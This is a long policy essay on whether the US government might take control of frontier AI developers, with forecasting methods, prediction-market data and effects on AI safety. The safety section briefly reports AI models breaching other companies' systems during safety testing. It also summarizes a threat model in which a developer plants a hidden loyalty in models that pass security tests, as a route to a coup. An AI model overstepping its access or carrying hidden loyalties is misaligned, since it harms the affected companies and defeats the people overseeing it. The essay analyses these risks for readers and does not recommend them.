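Publication protects AI developers much less than it protected cryptographers. A competent programmer can turn a published encryption method into a working product on an ordinary computer, but building a frontier model from a published training method also takes thousands of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and an experienced team. The US government can restrict all three to some extent, and it already controls exports of the chips.

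Recalling a model whose weights are already public is as hopeless as recalling PGP. A mathematical discovery made with AI would also be hard to contain, because it can fit in a short paper however expensive it was to find. For that reason, the NSA's reported request in late 2026 for a pause in AI cryptography research resembles the 1970s disputes more closely than the June export order does. But three companies are far easier to persuade than researchers at many universities, and companies rarely publish against their own interests.

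Foreign competition partly protects American developers from government control. The best open-weight models come from China and trail the strongest American ones by months. A control on American models that lasted eight years, as the 40-bit limit did, would mostly send customers to those rivals. A control that lasted a few months could still give defenders useful time to repair their systems. This lag gives officials a reason to prefer short controls and to renew them for each new generation of models. The lag could grow if chip controls slow Chinese developers, which would make longer restrictions more attractive.

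Commercial pressure is stronger than in the 1990s because customers in every industry use these models, and it probably helped keep the June order brief. But software companies in the 1990s mostly wanted the same thing, whereas an AI developer can gain business when a competitor is restricted. The government is also a major customer and has its own reasons to want early and privileged access.

It is uncertain whether the courts would protect an AI developer. Bernstein's argument fits research papers and training code, which people write for others to read. It fits weights less well, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, and the government could more convincingly claim that it was controlling what the weights do. The appeals panel's objections to unlimited discretion and missing deadlines apply more readily to the secret review of new models, but the panel's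 opinion is not binding, and a court could consider those objections only if a developer sued.

Agencies were divided over AI in 2026 too. The White House discussed working with Anthropic while the Pentagon was blacklisting it. But frontier developers have no equivalent of the NSF, which paid for open research and had its own reasons to defend it. They pay for their own research, and the director of the NSA decides which models fall under the pre-release review.

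## Turning signs into a probability

In 2026 American officials threatened frontier developers, restricted them, negotiated with them and bought from them, sometimes in the same month. A forecaster can combine such mixed evidence by finding out how often similar disputes ended in government control and then adjusting that figure for the signs in the current dispute. The work has seven steps:

1. Write a question with a deadline and a test that will settle it.
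2. Choose a comparison class, meaning the past cases most like the present one.
3. Set a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in those cases.
4. Give each sign a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the sign appears before the outcome than when the outcome does not follow.
5. Correct for overlap between signs that share a cause.
6. Update the probability when something new happens.
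7. Record every forecast and score it after the deadline.

The inputs are partly guesses, so the probability is rough. But writing down the inputs lets two people who disagree find out which input they disagree about.

### Writing a question that events can settle

People use "nationalization" for anything from a licensing rule to a seizure, so a question that uses the word may have no clear answer even after its deadline. Three narrower questions cover increasingly severe outcomes. Each outcome counts only if it happens to an American frontier developer by the end of 2028.

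| Outcome | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Binding veto over release | A law, order or signed agreement forbids the developer to release a model without federal approval, and lasts at least six months |
| Compelled supply | The developer objects but delivers a model under a federal order that removes its usage limits |
| Majority ownership or operational control | For at least six months, the government holds most of the voting shares or can overrule managers on development and release |

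These need separate forecasts because progress towards one can make another less likely. Prediction Hunt's *Anthropic Equity Stake Odds Drop to 23%* reported that the odds of the US government taking a stake in Anthropic fell after the June export order. The article argued that the White House had gained control of the company's products without paying for any shares.

The six-month minimum is a choice that excludes the 18-day export order and the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6. Someone who cares about short interventions would need a separate question.

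A good test also settles borderline cases in advance. Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?* counts convertible rights treated as equity as a stake, along with shares held through a sovereign wealth fund. This would cover the fund OpenAI has proposed. Where a question needs judgment, *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a panel that agrees to decide the answer.

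A small difference in a forecasting question's wording can change whether an event counts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, Commerce issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

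### Past disputes by opening move and outcome

The tally below covers 28 disputes over oil, telephone and radio networks, and cryptography. It sorts them by the government's opening move and records the most severe outcome that followed. For these older industries, a veto means a binding ban on selling, publishing or connecting something for at least six months.

| Opening move | Disputes | Veto | Compelled supply | Majority ownership or control | None of these |
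|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for money or shares | 8: Mexico, Iran, Libya, Saudi Arabia (1948 and 1968), Yukos, Venezuela (2007), United States (1970s) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Regulatory action or licence threat | 6: Sakhalin-2, Kashagan, AT&T (1913), Global Crossing, Google and Meta's cable, China Telecom | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wartime law | 2: radio stations (1917), telephone and telegraph (1918) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
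| Limit on research, publication or export | 5: IEEE symposium, Davida, Nicolai, PGP, encryption exports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Request or voluntary scheme | 4: GE's radio sale, review of cryptography papers, Clipper, Qwest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Order for access to data | 3: Lavabit, San Bernardino iPhone, Britain and Apple | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 14 |

Several of these classifications are debatable. Sakhalin-2 and Venezuela count as majority ownership because the state's company ended up with more than half of each project, although foreign companies stayed as partners. Britain's order to Apple counts as a veto because Apple withdrew the feature in response, but the courts have not decided whether the order is lawful.

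Half of the disputes ended in one of the three outcomes, but that is far too high for a base rate because so many of the disputes are famous oil takeovers. The sample is also small, with two to eight cases in each row, and seven of the nine cases of ownership or control come from oil.

The tally includes 14 disputes between the US government and companies or researchers since 1945, which are a closer comparison class. Three ended in a veto, one in compelled supply and none in majority ownership or control.

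### Estimating events that have rarely happened

Zero cases out of 14 does not mean that the chance is zero. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, treats every possible rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible before looking at the data. If an outcome has occurred *k* times in *n* cases, the rule estimates its chance in the next case as

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

For the 14 American disputes, the formula gives a probability of 25 percent (4/16) for a veto, about 13 percent (2/16) for compelled supply, and about 6 percent (1/16) for majority ownership or control.

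These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even if the true rate of takeovers were 15 percent, 14 disputes in a row would end without one about a tenth of the time. The estimate also depends on the assumption behind the formula and on which cases are counted. A common alternative formula, (*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1), gives more weight to very low and very high rates, and gives a 3 percent chance of a takeover. Counting the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG as a takeover raises Laplace's estimate to 2/17, or 12 percent.

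Other comparison classes give quite different starting points. Oil-producing countries founded majority state-owned companies at a rate of 3 percent a year, or about 9 percent over three years. That rate covers countries with and without a dispute, so it is not directly comparable with the 6 percent.

The essay *Will the US government control the first AGI?* looked at who developed important technologies from 1880 to 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The US government controlled the development of 7.7 of 27.5 technologies, or 28 percent, with shared projects counted as fractions. The share was 35 percent during the world wars and the Cold War and 19 percent in other years. It was 38 percent for very expensive projects, which is relevant to AI.

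This 28 percent is a poor base rate for a takeover because the essay counts technologies that the government developed itself or through contractors, not cases where officials took control from a company that already had the technology. The figure would be more useful for estimating the chance that the government starts its own AI project. According to the essay, its data also leave out some obvious cases, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

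### Weighing the signs

A sign is evidence for the outcome only if it is more common before that outcome than otherwise. The likelihood ratio is the first frequency divided by the second, and a sign raises the probability if its ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1. Tax claims preceded every kind of ending in the oil disputes, so a new tax claim has a ratio close to 1 and should barely change a forecast.

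An analyst can estimate rough ratios from the tally. Two of the nine disputes that ended in ownership or control began with wartime laws, compared with none of the other 19. After Laplace's correction, the shares are 3/11 and 1/21, a ratio of about 6. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for limits on research, publication or export, since none of those disputes led to a takeover. But one more case in which a wartime law did not lead to a takeover would cut the ratio of 6 to 3, so the analyst must also rely on judgment.

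To apply the ratios, the forecaster first converts the probability to odds by dividing it by the chance that the event does not happen. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by each ratio and converts the new odds back to a probability by dividing them by one plus the new odds.

Suppose someone is forecasting majority ownership or control, starting from 3 percent. Every input in this example is illustrative.

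| Step | Illustrative ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.031 | 3% |
| A committee approves a bill that funds a takeover | 4 | 0.124 | 11% |
| Officials ask which staff could run the systems without the managers | 2 | 0.247 | 20% |
| A court strikes down an order against the company | 0.5 | 0.124 | 11% |

The court ruling cancels the effect of the officials' question, which leaves the forecast at about 11 percent. The committee vote is a strong sign, but the forecast is still modest because the starting probability was low.

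### Correcting for overlap

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each sign adds new information. Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of 3 percent and sees four signs, each with an illustrative ratio of 3. If the signs are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and the probability rises to about 71 percent.

Suppose all four signs come from one quarrel, in which a minister insults the company, cancels its contract, bans its products and warns its customers. Once the quarrel has begun, the other steps are likely whether or not a takeover follows, so the forecaster might count the whole dispute once, with an illustrative ratio of 5. This is a little higher than the ratio for a single sign because a quarrel is worse if it escalates. The probability is then about 13 percent.

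Accounting for overlap between signs changes the answer more than any other step. For each new sign, it helps to ask how surprising it would be to someone who already knew about the earlier ones and did not expect a takeover. The Pentagon's deadline, the ban on federal use and the order to contractors all came out of the same dispute within four days in February 2026, so they should share one likelihood ratio.

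### Two readings of 2026

The public record of 2026 shows both escalation and retreat, so reasonable analysts could read it very differently. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reported both that the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and that it had limited the release of GPT-5.6.

In the example below, both estimate the probability of a binding veto over release by the end of 2028, starting from the 25 percent that the American disputes suggest. Their ratios are illustrative.

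| Event in 2026 | Alarmed analyst | Sceptical analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's bans and designations | 1.5 | 1 |
| August judgment for Anthropic and September ruling against it | 1 | 0.8 |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lifting of the order after 18 days | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 and official choice of early users | 3 | 1.5 |
| NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research | 1.5 | 1 |
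| Continued government use of Anthropic's models | 1 | 0.8 |
| Probability if all signs are independent | 78% | 19% |

The sceptic's best argument is that officials changed the launch of GPT-5.6 without any binding rule, so the administration may have little reason to ask Congress for a licensing law. The alarmed analyst would reply that informal practices often become formal, as the security review of telecom licences did after about two decades, and that senators from both parties already want mandatory testing.

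They also disagree about the courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record against Anthropic "slim", which suggests that judges will demand evidence before they accept a veto. But the D.C. Circuit upheld one designation a month later, so the alarmed analyst treats the two rulings as canceling out.

Continued purchases are the most ambiguous sign. An agency that is a satisfied customer has less reason to take control, but one that depends on a model may want to prevent anyone from withdrawing it. The government has also been inconsistent. While other agencies were reportedly adopting Mythos, the Pentagon's technology chief said in June that his department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's systems, according to the news site MeriTalk.

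Both analysts should still correct for overlap, because the export order, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the request about cryptography all arose largely from worry about what new models can do to computer security. If they count the three events as one sign, the alarmed analyst's estimate falls from 78 to 62 percent with that sign at 4, and the sceptic's falls from 19 to 18 percent with it at 2.

Using the alarmed analyst's figure of 4 for those three events would raise the sceptic's estimate only to 30 percent. Most of the remaining gap comes from the Pentagon dispute and the signs of retreat. The two analysts would learn more from arguing about why Commerce lifted its order than from collecting more examples of pressure.

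The record gives less reason to expect the other two outcomes. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act but apparently dropped the threat within days. OpenAI offered the government a small stake, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had not done the same. A passive 5 percent holding is far from a majority, so both analysts could reasonably stay close to the 6 percent starting point for ownership or control.

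### What forecasters and markets have predicted

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, has a question on whether the US government will take "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. PredictMarketCap (2026) and Octagon, two websites that track such markets, recorded its price.

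Manifold uses play money and lets anyone write a question, so its definitions vary widely:

- Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* requires "direct managerial authority", and a matching question covers OpenAI.
- Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* also counts a power to override the board on core decisions.
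- Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* separates "hard" nationalization, which means majority ownership or comprehensive control, from a much broader "soft" kind.
- Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* counts either ownership or control of a major laboratory.
- CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* displays another Manifold question, with 39 forecasters.

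| Outcome | Deadline | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control of any AI company or project (Kalshi) | Before 2030 | March 18, 2026 | 37% |
| Same question | Before 2030 | June 2026 | 40% |
| Control of OpenAI or its major technologies (Manifold) | Before 2030 | November 2024 | 37% |
| Same question | Before 2030 | February 2026 | 21% |
| Control of Anthropic or its major technologies (Manifold) | Before 2030 | April 2026 | 23% |
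| Functional control of Anthropic (Manifold) | End of 2027 | April 2026 | 14% |
| "Hard" nationalization of any frontier developer (Manifold) | Before 2030 | September 2025 | 47% |
| "Soft" nationalization of any frontier developer (Manifold) | Before 2030 | September 2025 | 78% |
| Nationalization of a major laboratory (Manifold) | Before 2029 | September 2025 | 23% |
| Nationalization of a top US laboratory (Manifold) | By 2030 | June 2026 | 65% |
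| Restriction of an initial release by the US, UK or EU (expert survey) | By 2030 | May–June 2026 | 50% |

These numbers are far higher than the 6 percent from the tally. One reason is that many of them cover any company and define control more loosely. The "soft" question, for example, requires only one condition from each of two categories. Compulsory cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's usual ones would satisfy the operational category, and a government share with veto rights would satisfy the financial one.

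Thin trading is another reason for caution. The September 2025 questions on "hard" nationalization and on a major laboratory had nine traders each. One gave 47 percent and the other 23 percent, a difference that one extra year can hardly explain. The functional-control question had four traders. The Kalshi price fell nine points on April 16 and rose nine points two days later, without any known cause, when only 419 contracts had been traded in total.

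The experts' 50 percent is easier to interpret because the same people gave estimates for several dates. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance of a restricted release by 2028 and 75 percent by 2034. Those who expected one early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and to new European enforcement powers. Those who expected one later argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary.

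Estimates for small government stakes were mostly lower. In June the forecasting service FutureSearch (2026) put the chance of any federal stake in Anthropic by January 2027 at 20 percent. The government was taking minority stakes in quantum computing companies and negotiating with OpenAI, but Anthropic was not part of those talks.

A price can also fall just because time passes. According to an investment article on Webull, the odds that the government would nationalize SpaceX, which now owns xAI, by January 2027 fell from about 11 percent in August 2025 to about 4 percent in July 2026. A constant monthly risk would have produced almost exactly that fall without any news, because only six of the original 17 months remained. By the same calculation, the passage of time accounts for nearly half of the drop in the odds on the OpenAI question between November 2024 and February 2026.

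### Keeping score

The Pentagon dispute has already tested some forecasts. On March 12, 2026, the essay *Anthropic vs USG* estimated a 43 percent chance that Anthropic would still be a designated supply-chain risk on May 1. The estimate came from 200,000 simulations of how the two lawsuits might unfold. The essay compared Anthropic with Chinese companies that had challenged their placement on similar Pentagon lists. Xiaomi and Luokung won quick injunctions, and the Pentagon removed AMEC from its list before a judge ruled.

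An earlier version of the model gave only 14 percent because the author wrongly thought either court could suspend both designations. The revised essay called a split between the two courts the most likely way for the designation to survive, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported such a split in April.

The Brier score is a simple way to grade such forecasts. It is the square of the gap between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

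| Forecast from March 2026 | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation in force on May 1, first model | 14% | Yes | 0.74 |
| Designation in force on May 1, revised model | 43% | Yes | 0.32 |
| Designation in force on May 1, users of the forecasting site Metaculus | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Injunction against the Pentagon (Manifold, March 7) | 74% | Yes | 0.07 |
| Defense Production Act used on Anthropic by July (Manifold, March 25) | 13% | No | 0.02 |

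The gap between the two versions of the model shows how much a forecaster can gain by learning which court or agency decides what, though one dispute cannot show who forecasts best. The author also forecast the practical outcome separately from the legal one, giving a 91 percent chance that Anthropic would remain effectively shut out of federal business even if it won in court.

### False alarms and missed signals

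**Counting headlines** produces false alarms because a single event can generate hundreds of articles, and many of them report opinions rather than government actions. In June, Fortune quoted Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, warning that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" AI developers. Manifold's price for government control of OpenAI once jumped 15 points when Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay predicting a state AI project. Bills can also mislead, as those for a public telegraph did for decades.

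Another mistake is to treat bargaining as proof of intent. jhallard describes the Pentagon dispute as an "opening volley" in a longer struggle. Traders were calmer, according to *Mantic Monday*, a March 2026 column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The market's estimate of Anthropic's value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the designation but recovered within a day or two. The column predicted that Anthropic's big investors, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, would persuade Hegseth to enforce only the letter of the law.

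The traders were right about Anthropic's finances, since investors valued the company far more highly by May, but they were too confident that the designation would be struck down. They gave it a 28 percent chance of surviving, and one of the two designations was still in force in the autumn. A government that is only negotiating usually stops when the company concedes, so its response to a concession is the most informative sign. Russia refused the payments Yukos offered, while the Commerce Department lifted its order once Anthropic had made commitments. Even when the government stops, the concession itself may give it the right to make decisions that had belonged to the company.

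Quiet compliance causes the opposite error. The tally lists GE's abandoned radio sale under "none of these", even though the Navy got what it wanted without an order. *Anthropic vs USG* names six companies that sued over the Pentagon's lists of Chinese companies and mentions 127 others that didn't sue. A forecaster who studied only the lawsuits would conclude that companies usually defeat such measures. Silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing is happening. Its likelihood ratio should be close to 1 unless a company that resisted would probably have announced it, as Anthropic did in February and June.

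Hindsight makes old signs, such as Russia's first tax claim against Yukos, look clearer than they were. Forecasters can best guard against this by writing down each ratio, with the date and their reason for it, before they know the outcome. If they later change a ratio, they should keep the old entry.

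## What such conflicts do to AI safety

How likely a government is to take control of a developer is a separate question from whether its control would make AI safer. AI safety means preventing serious harm from people who misuse models and from models that act against their developers' intentions. Conflict with a government can change the limits developers put on their models, what they disclose, who tests their work and how much power a small group can gain. Only some of these effects were visible in 2026.

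### Limits on use

A developer that could lose billions of dollars for banning a use of its models has less reason to keep the ban. Anthropic kept its two bans even after the Pentagon blacklisted it, but other developers may have reacted differently. The best evidence about them comes from contract records that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the wording came from an early draft, that it rejected the clause and that the Pentagon removed it. Some details count against this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is labeled a draft. On February 6, OpenAI and the government also signed a document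 agreeing to a contract with the same version number as the one containing the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

If OpenAI's account is right, it refused a Pentagon demand about its model's behaviour and kept the contract, so refusal does not always bring punishment. If the clause stayed in the contract, OpenAI accepted it three weeks before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, so the blacklisting cannot explain OpenAI's decision. Neither version shows that Anthropic's punishment made a rival drop its limits.

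The Pentagon may also have had an innocent reason for the request. Military work can require a model that will discuss explosives, and needless refusals can delay urgent tasks. But training a model to refuse less could make it more willing to carry out an unlawful order. The Pentagon redacted much of the released document, so outsiders cannot tell whether the request made exceptions for unlawful orders.

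The main argument for letting governments set the limits is that voters choose governments, whereas a chief executive's red lines can be arbitrary and can disappear when the company changes hands. OpenAI accepts this principle in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation that leaves the final decision on rules and safeguards to democratic governments. The principle strongly supports a law that legislators debate and the public can read, but gives much less support to a clause in a redacted contract that became public because a news organization sued.

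### Candour about dangerous abilities

Anthropic gave officials a reason to intervene when it announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Other developers might decide to say less about their own models as a result. That would be bad for safety, because the company that builds a model is often the first to learn what it can do.

Developers continued to publish research and disclose safety incidents after the June export order. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on July 28, described attacks on HAWK and a weakened version of AES. In early August, Fortune reported that Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. On August 26, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models'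 break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

OpenAI's next disclosure is the most informative. On September 1 it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Officials had delayed GPT-5.6 two months earlier, although OpenAI rated that model below "critical", so the company had good reason to keep quiet about Astra. Its announcement suggests that fear of intervention is not always enough to silence developers.

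However, the companies had other motives to speak. OpenAI could hardly hide a break-in at another company. It and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a warning about a dangerous ability also advertises a powerful model. Outsiders also cannot count the discoveries that developers chose not to announce. The record shows that developers still disclose some dangers, but they may have become more selective.

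By December, disclosure had become more guarded, and Anthropic and OpenAI left their methods out of their joint statement on cryptography. The danger may explain the change, because the later findings, unlike the July attacks, concern systems in wide use. Researchers often delay publishing such details until others can fix the systems. But while the details are secret, outside cryptographers cannot check the findings, whereas anyone with the code can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running it.

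### Access for independent testers

Governments can restrict outside scrutiny by limiting who can see a model or the rules for testing it. The White House's unpublished AI review framework was expected to include nondisclosure requirements, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If those requirements cover test results, a developer that finds a danger in its own model could be unable to warn anyone else.

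The clearest case of lost access was the September request that Britain's AI Security Institute wait for US review. Stan reported that the White House's reason was "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model. By October 11 the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal limited the damage but showed that the institute's access depended on a private request that officials could make or withdraw within weeks.

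Government testers can also find dangers that other testers miss. OpenAI points out in its proposal that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can match. For example, if intelligence officers know which step has stopped a hostile group from making a biological weapon, they can test whether a model helps with that step. The developer may not know that the step matters.

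The federal testing centre has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs to reflect the priorities of the commerce secretary and the president. Political priorities can therefore influence what the centre examines. The staff's informal reports to the White House have also raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

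A Semafor column acknowledged the complaint that nobody approves medicines or tests cars using secret methods, but argued that the government does not yet have much of a method to hide. If so, publishing the framework would reveal little to an attacker, and outside researchers could help improve it. Classified tests give a government secret knowledge, but they are most useful when they add to independent tests rather than replace them, because independent testers can point out the government's mistakes.

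### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, seize control of a country. A coup has always needed help from soldiers and officials, and their refusal can stop it. AI that could do their work would remove this protection. The essay describes three ways in which that could happen:

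- Political or military leaders replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone at a developer builds a hidden loyalty into models, which pass security tests and later act for that person inside the armed forces or government.
- A small group keeps the strongest models for itself and uses them to gain a decisive advantage in weapons, cyberattack, persuasion and strategy.

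State control could raise the risk of a power grab by putting the army and the models it relies on under the same leaders. A model trained to refuse almost nothing would be especially dangerous then, because a model's refusal might be the only remaining check on those leaders. But state control could also lower the risk, since the person planning to seize power might be the developer's chief executive. Government inspectors could search the company's models for hidden loyalties or notice that it was keeping its best model for a few insiders.

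The effect on safety depends on who within the state holds the power. Someone plotting to seize power would have to deceive or defeat Congress, the courts and several agencies if each can inspect a project, but may need only the president's office if it controls access in secret. The government's choice of early users, if CNBC's report is right, is an example of this more concentrated control, though nothing public suggests that any official was planning to seize power in 2026.

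The essay recommends that developers enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for hidden loyalties and share their strongest systems with several institutions. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That last recommendation supports the Pentagon's wish not to depend on one company, but it is also a reason not to blacklist Anthropic, since doing so left the Pentagon with one fewer supplier.

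Armed forces could keep people in command even if AI could replace them, so that officers could still refuse an illegal order. But a country at war might hand more decisions to AI in order to act faster, and a leader who already controls loyal AI systems has little reason to accept new limits. The essay therefore recommends putting the protections in place before AI can help with a coup.

### Foreign rivals, users and staff

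Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that the more Washington treats frontier AI as an advantage to keep from China, the more Beijing will see American developers as part of a national security project. Beijing may then see a safety standard as an attempt to exclude China, and both governments may form closer ties with their own developers. As an alternative, he cites a suggestion by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, for an international body that might include China, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites.

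This is a plausible account of Chinese thinking, but the events of 2026 do not test it well. China was already restricting the movement of AI staff before the June export order. The NSA's reported use of Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks would worry Beijing even if Anthropic had chosen its customers freely. Better evidence would be an official Chinese document citing American control of developers as the reason for a new measure.

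Triolo also expects American restrictions to make open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive. This would matter for safety because a user who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. One Chinese developer's share price rose after the June order, which suggests that investors expected some customers to switch but does not show how many did. Customers have a reason to stay because the best American models remain ahead.

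The most visible reaction from researchers was the brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in support of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 30 people signed it, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. They feared that people would become less willing to debate AI's risks, but the brief shows that some researchers were still willing to criticize the government in public, although others may have stayed silent.

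A brief is also poor evidence that researchers would resign if the government took over. If they did, safety work would suffer most from the loss of people who understood a model's flaws. But some researchers might prefer a public project, especially one that put safety ahead of sales.

### The arguments for and against state control

Supporters of state control on safety grounds make three main arguments. One is that a government can better protect model weights from theft because it has better intelligence about foreign spies than a company does. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring.

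Another argument for government involvement is that only a government can stop a race between developers. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival, so each company has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to slow down. The government reportedly asked three developers at once to pause cryptography research, which no company could have arranged by itself.

The third argument is about accountability. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls for expropriating the AI companies, which he considers deeply dangerous and increasingly embedded in the security state. Public ownership would give voters some influence over people they cannot now remove. It would also bring the companies closer to the security state unless the new owner kept the models away from military and intelligence agencies.

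Opponents reply that a government can abuse the power it uses to prevent harm. The R Street Institute fears political influence over models' output, and cites the Federal Communications Commission chairman's threats to broadcasters' licences over their coverage. It expects officials to favour companies that please them. The institute also fears regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to protect the companies it oversees. In the 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn found capture so entrenched at the board that regulated American airlines that he helped to abolish the board.

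The airline example is relevant to AI because a government that owned or depended on a developer might overlook that developer's safety failures. But it is a weak guide to how much control dangerous models need. Airline regulators set fares and routes, and removing those controls helped by increasing competition. More competition between AI developers could also leave them less time for testing. The institute prefers general regulation and broad taxes to public stakes, but under general rules someone would still need the authority to stop a dangerous model.

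In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) proposes a middle course in which the state acts as a referee and sets up controlled environments for testing new tools. He was responding to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who argued for nationalizing parts of the industry. A referee avoids the conflict of interest that comes with ownership, but it must still be strong enough to enforce its decisions against a powerful company.

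The weakest part of the safety case for government control is the assumption that a government able to slow an AI race would do so. Trump rejected a longer review in May partly because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. A government that took over the leading developers to win that race might push them to move faster. Opponents of control are least convincing when they treat private developers as a reliable check on one another, since competition can lead them all to take the same risk.

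### One national project or several private ones

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research group Forethought, compares a single project to build artificial general intelligence with several competing ones. Forethought also published the essay on coups, so the two analyses are not independent.

| Issue | Likely effect of a single project | Why the effect is uncertain |
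|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less racing | Regulation could also reduce it, and teams inside one project might still compete |
| Racing with China | Unclear | Pooled chips could extend the US lead, but China might respond by speeding up |
| Theft of model weights | Unclear | One project may be easier to defend, but spies would try harder to rob it |
| Concentration of power | More concentration | Good checks could limit it, and power might concentrate among private developers anyway |

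A larger lead over China could help safety by giving developers time to pause when their models became dangerous. Building AI faster at first might therefore allow more caution later. But bureaucracy could slow a single project down. Even if the project gained a larger lead, leaders who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

Competition can also improve safety. Rival developers have a reason to look for flaws in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Anthropic did something similar in June, when it ran rivals' models to argue that the bypass of Fable 5 revealed nothing unique. It acted out of self-interest, but it gave officials a comparison they could check.

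Forethought's main conclusion is that nobody should be confident about whether one AI project would be better or worse than several. It tentatively judges that one would probably be worse, because centralizing would remove competitors, reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI and tie the project closely to the government. A single project could promise to sell access and accept oversight, but its leaders could reverse those policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

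This judgment depends partly on how one weighs the risk of an AI catastrophe against the risk of concentrated power. Forethought's analysis puts the chance of catastrophe from AI acting against human intentions below 10 percent, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who thinks that danger is much greater might accept more concentrated power for a better chance to pause AI development. Forethought also concedes that several private projects might be impossible to secure, or that regulation might fail to slow the race between them.

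The events of 2026 complicate the comparison because Forethought relies on separate companies to act as independent centres of power. If one government office chooses the early users of every company's models and can ask all the companies to stop the same research, the companies are less independent than their separate ownership suggests. A country could then have several projects and still concentrate much of the power over them.

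A single project may not be inevitable, despite the enormous cost of training. Two projects can split the market and both profit if its total revenue is more than double the cost of one project. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and a government can meet its security needs through contracts with several companies. A developer whose AI rapidly improved itself might still get far ahead of every rival. One proposed remedy is to make the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model.

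Some arrangements combine features of both systems. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models slightly behind the frontier with companies that adapt and sell them. Or private developers could keep competing but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. This would preserve private ownership while giving the central body control over an important decision.

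Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* considers a third option and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Sharing control of the project between countries could make it harder for one government to misuse it. But the governments would first have to agree on who could use the resulting AGI, and Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the same question.

### Safeguards each side accepts

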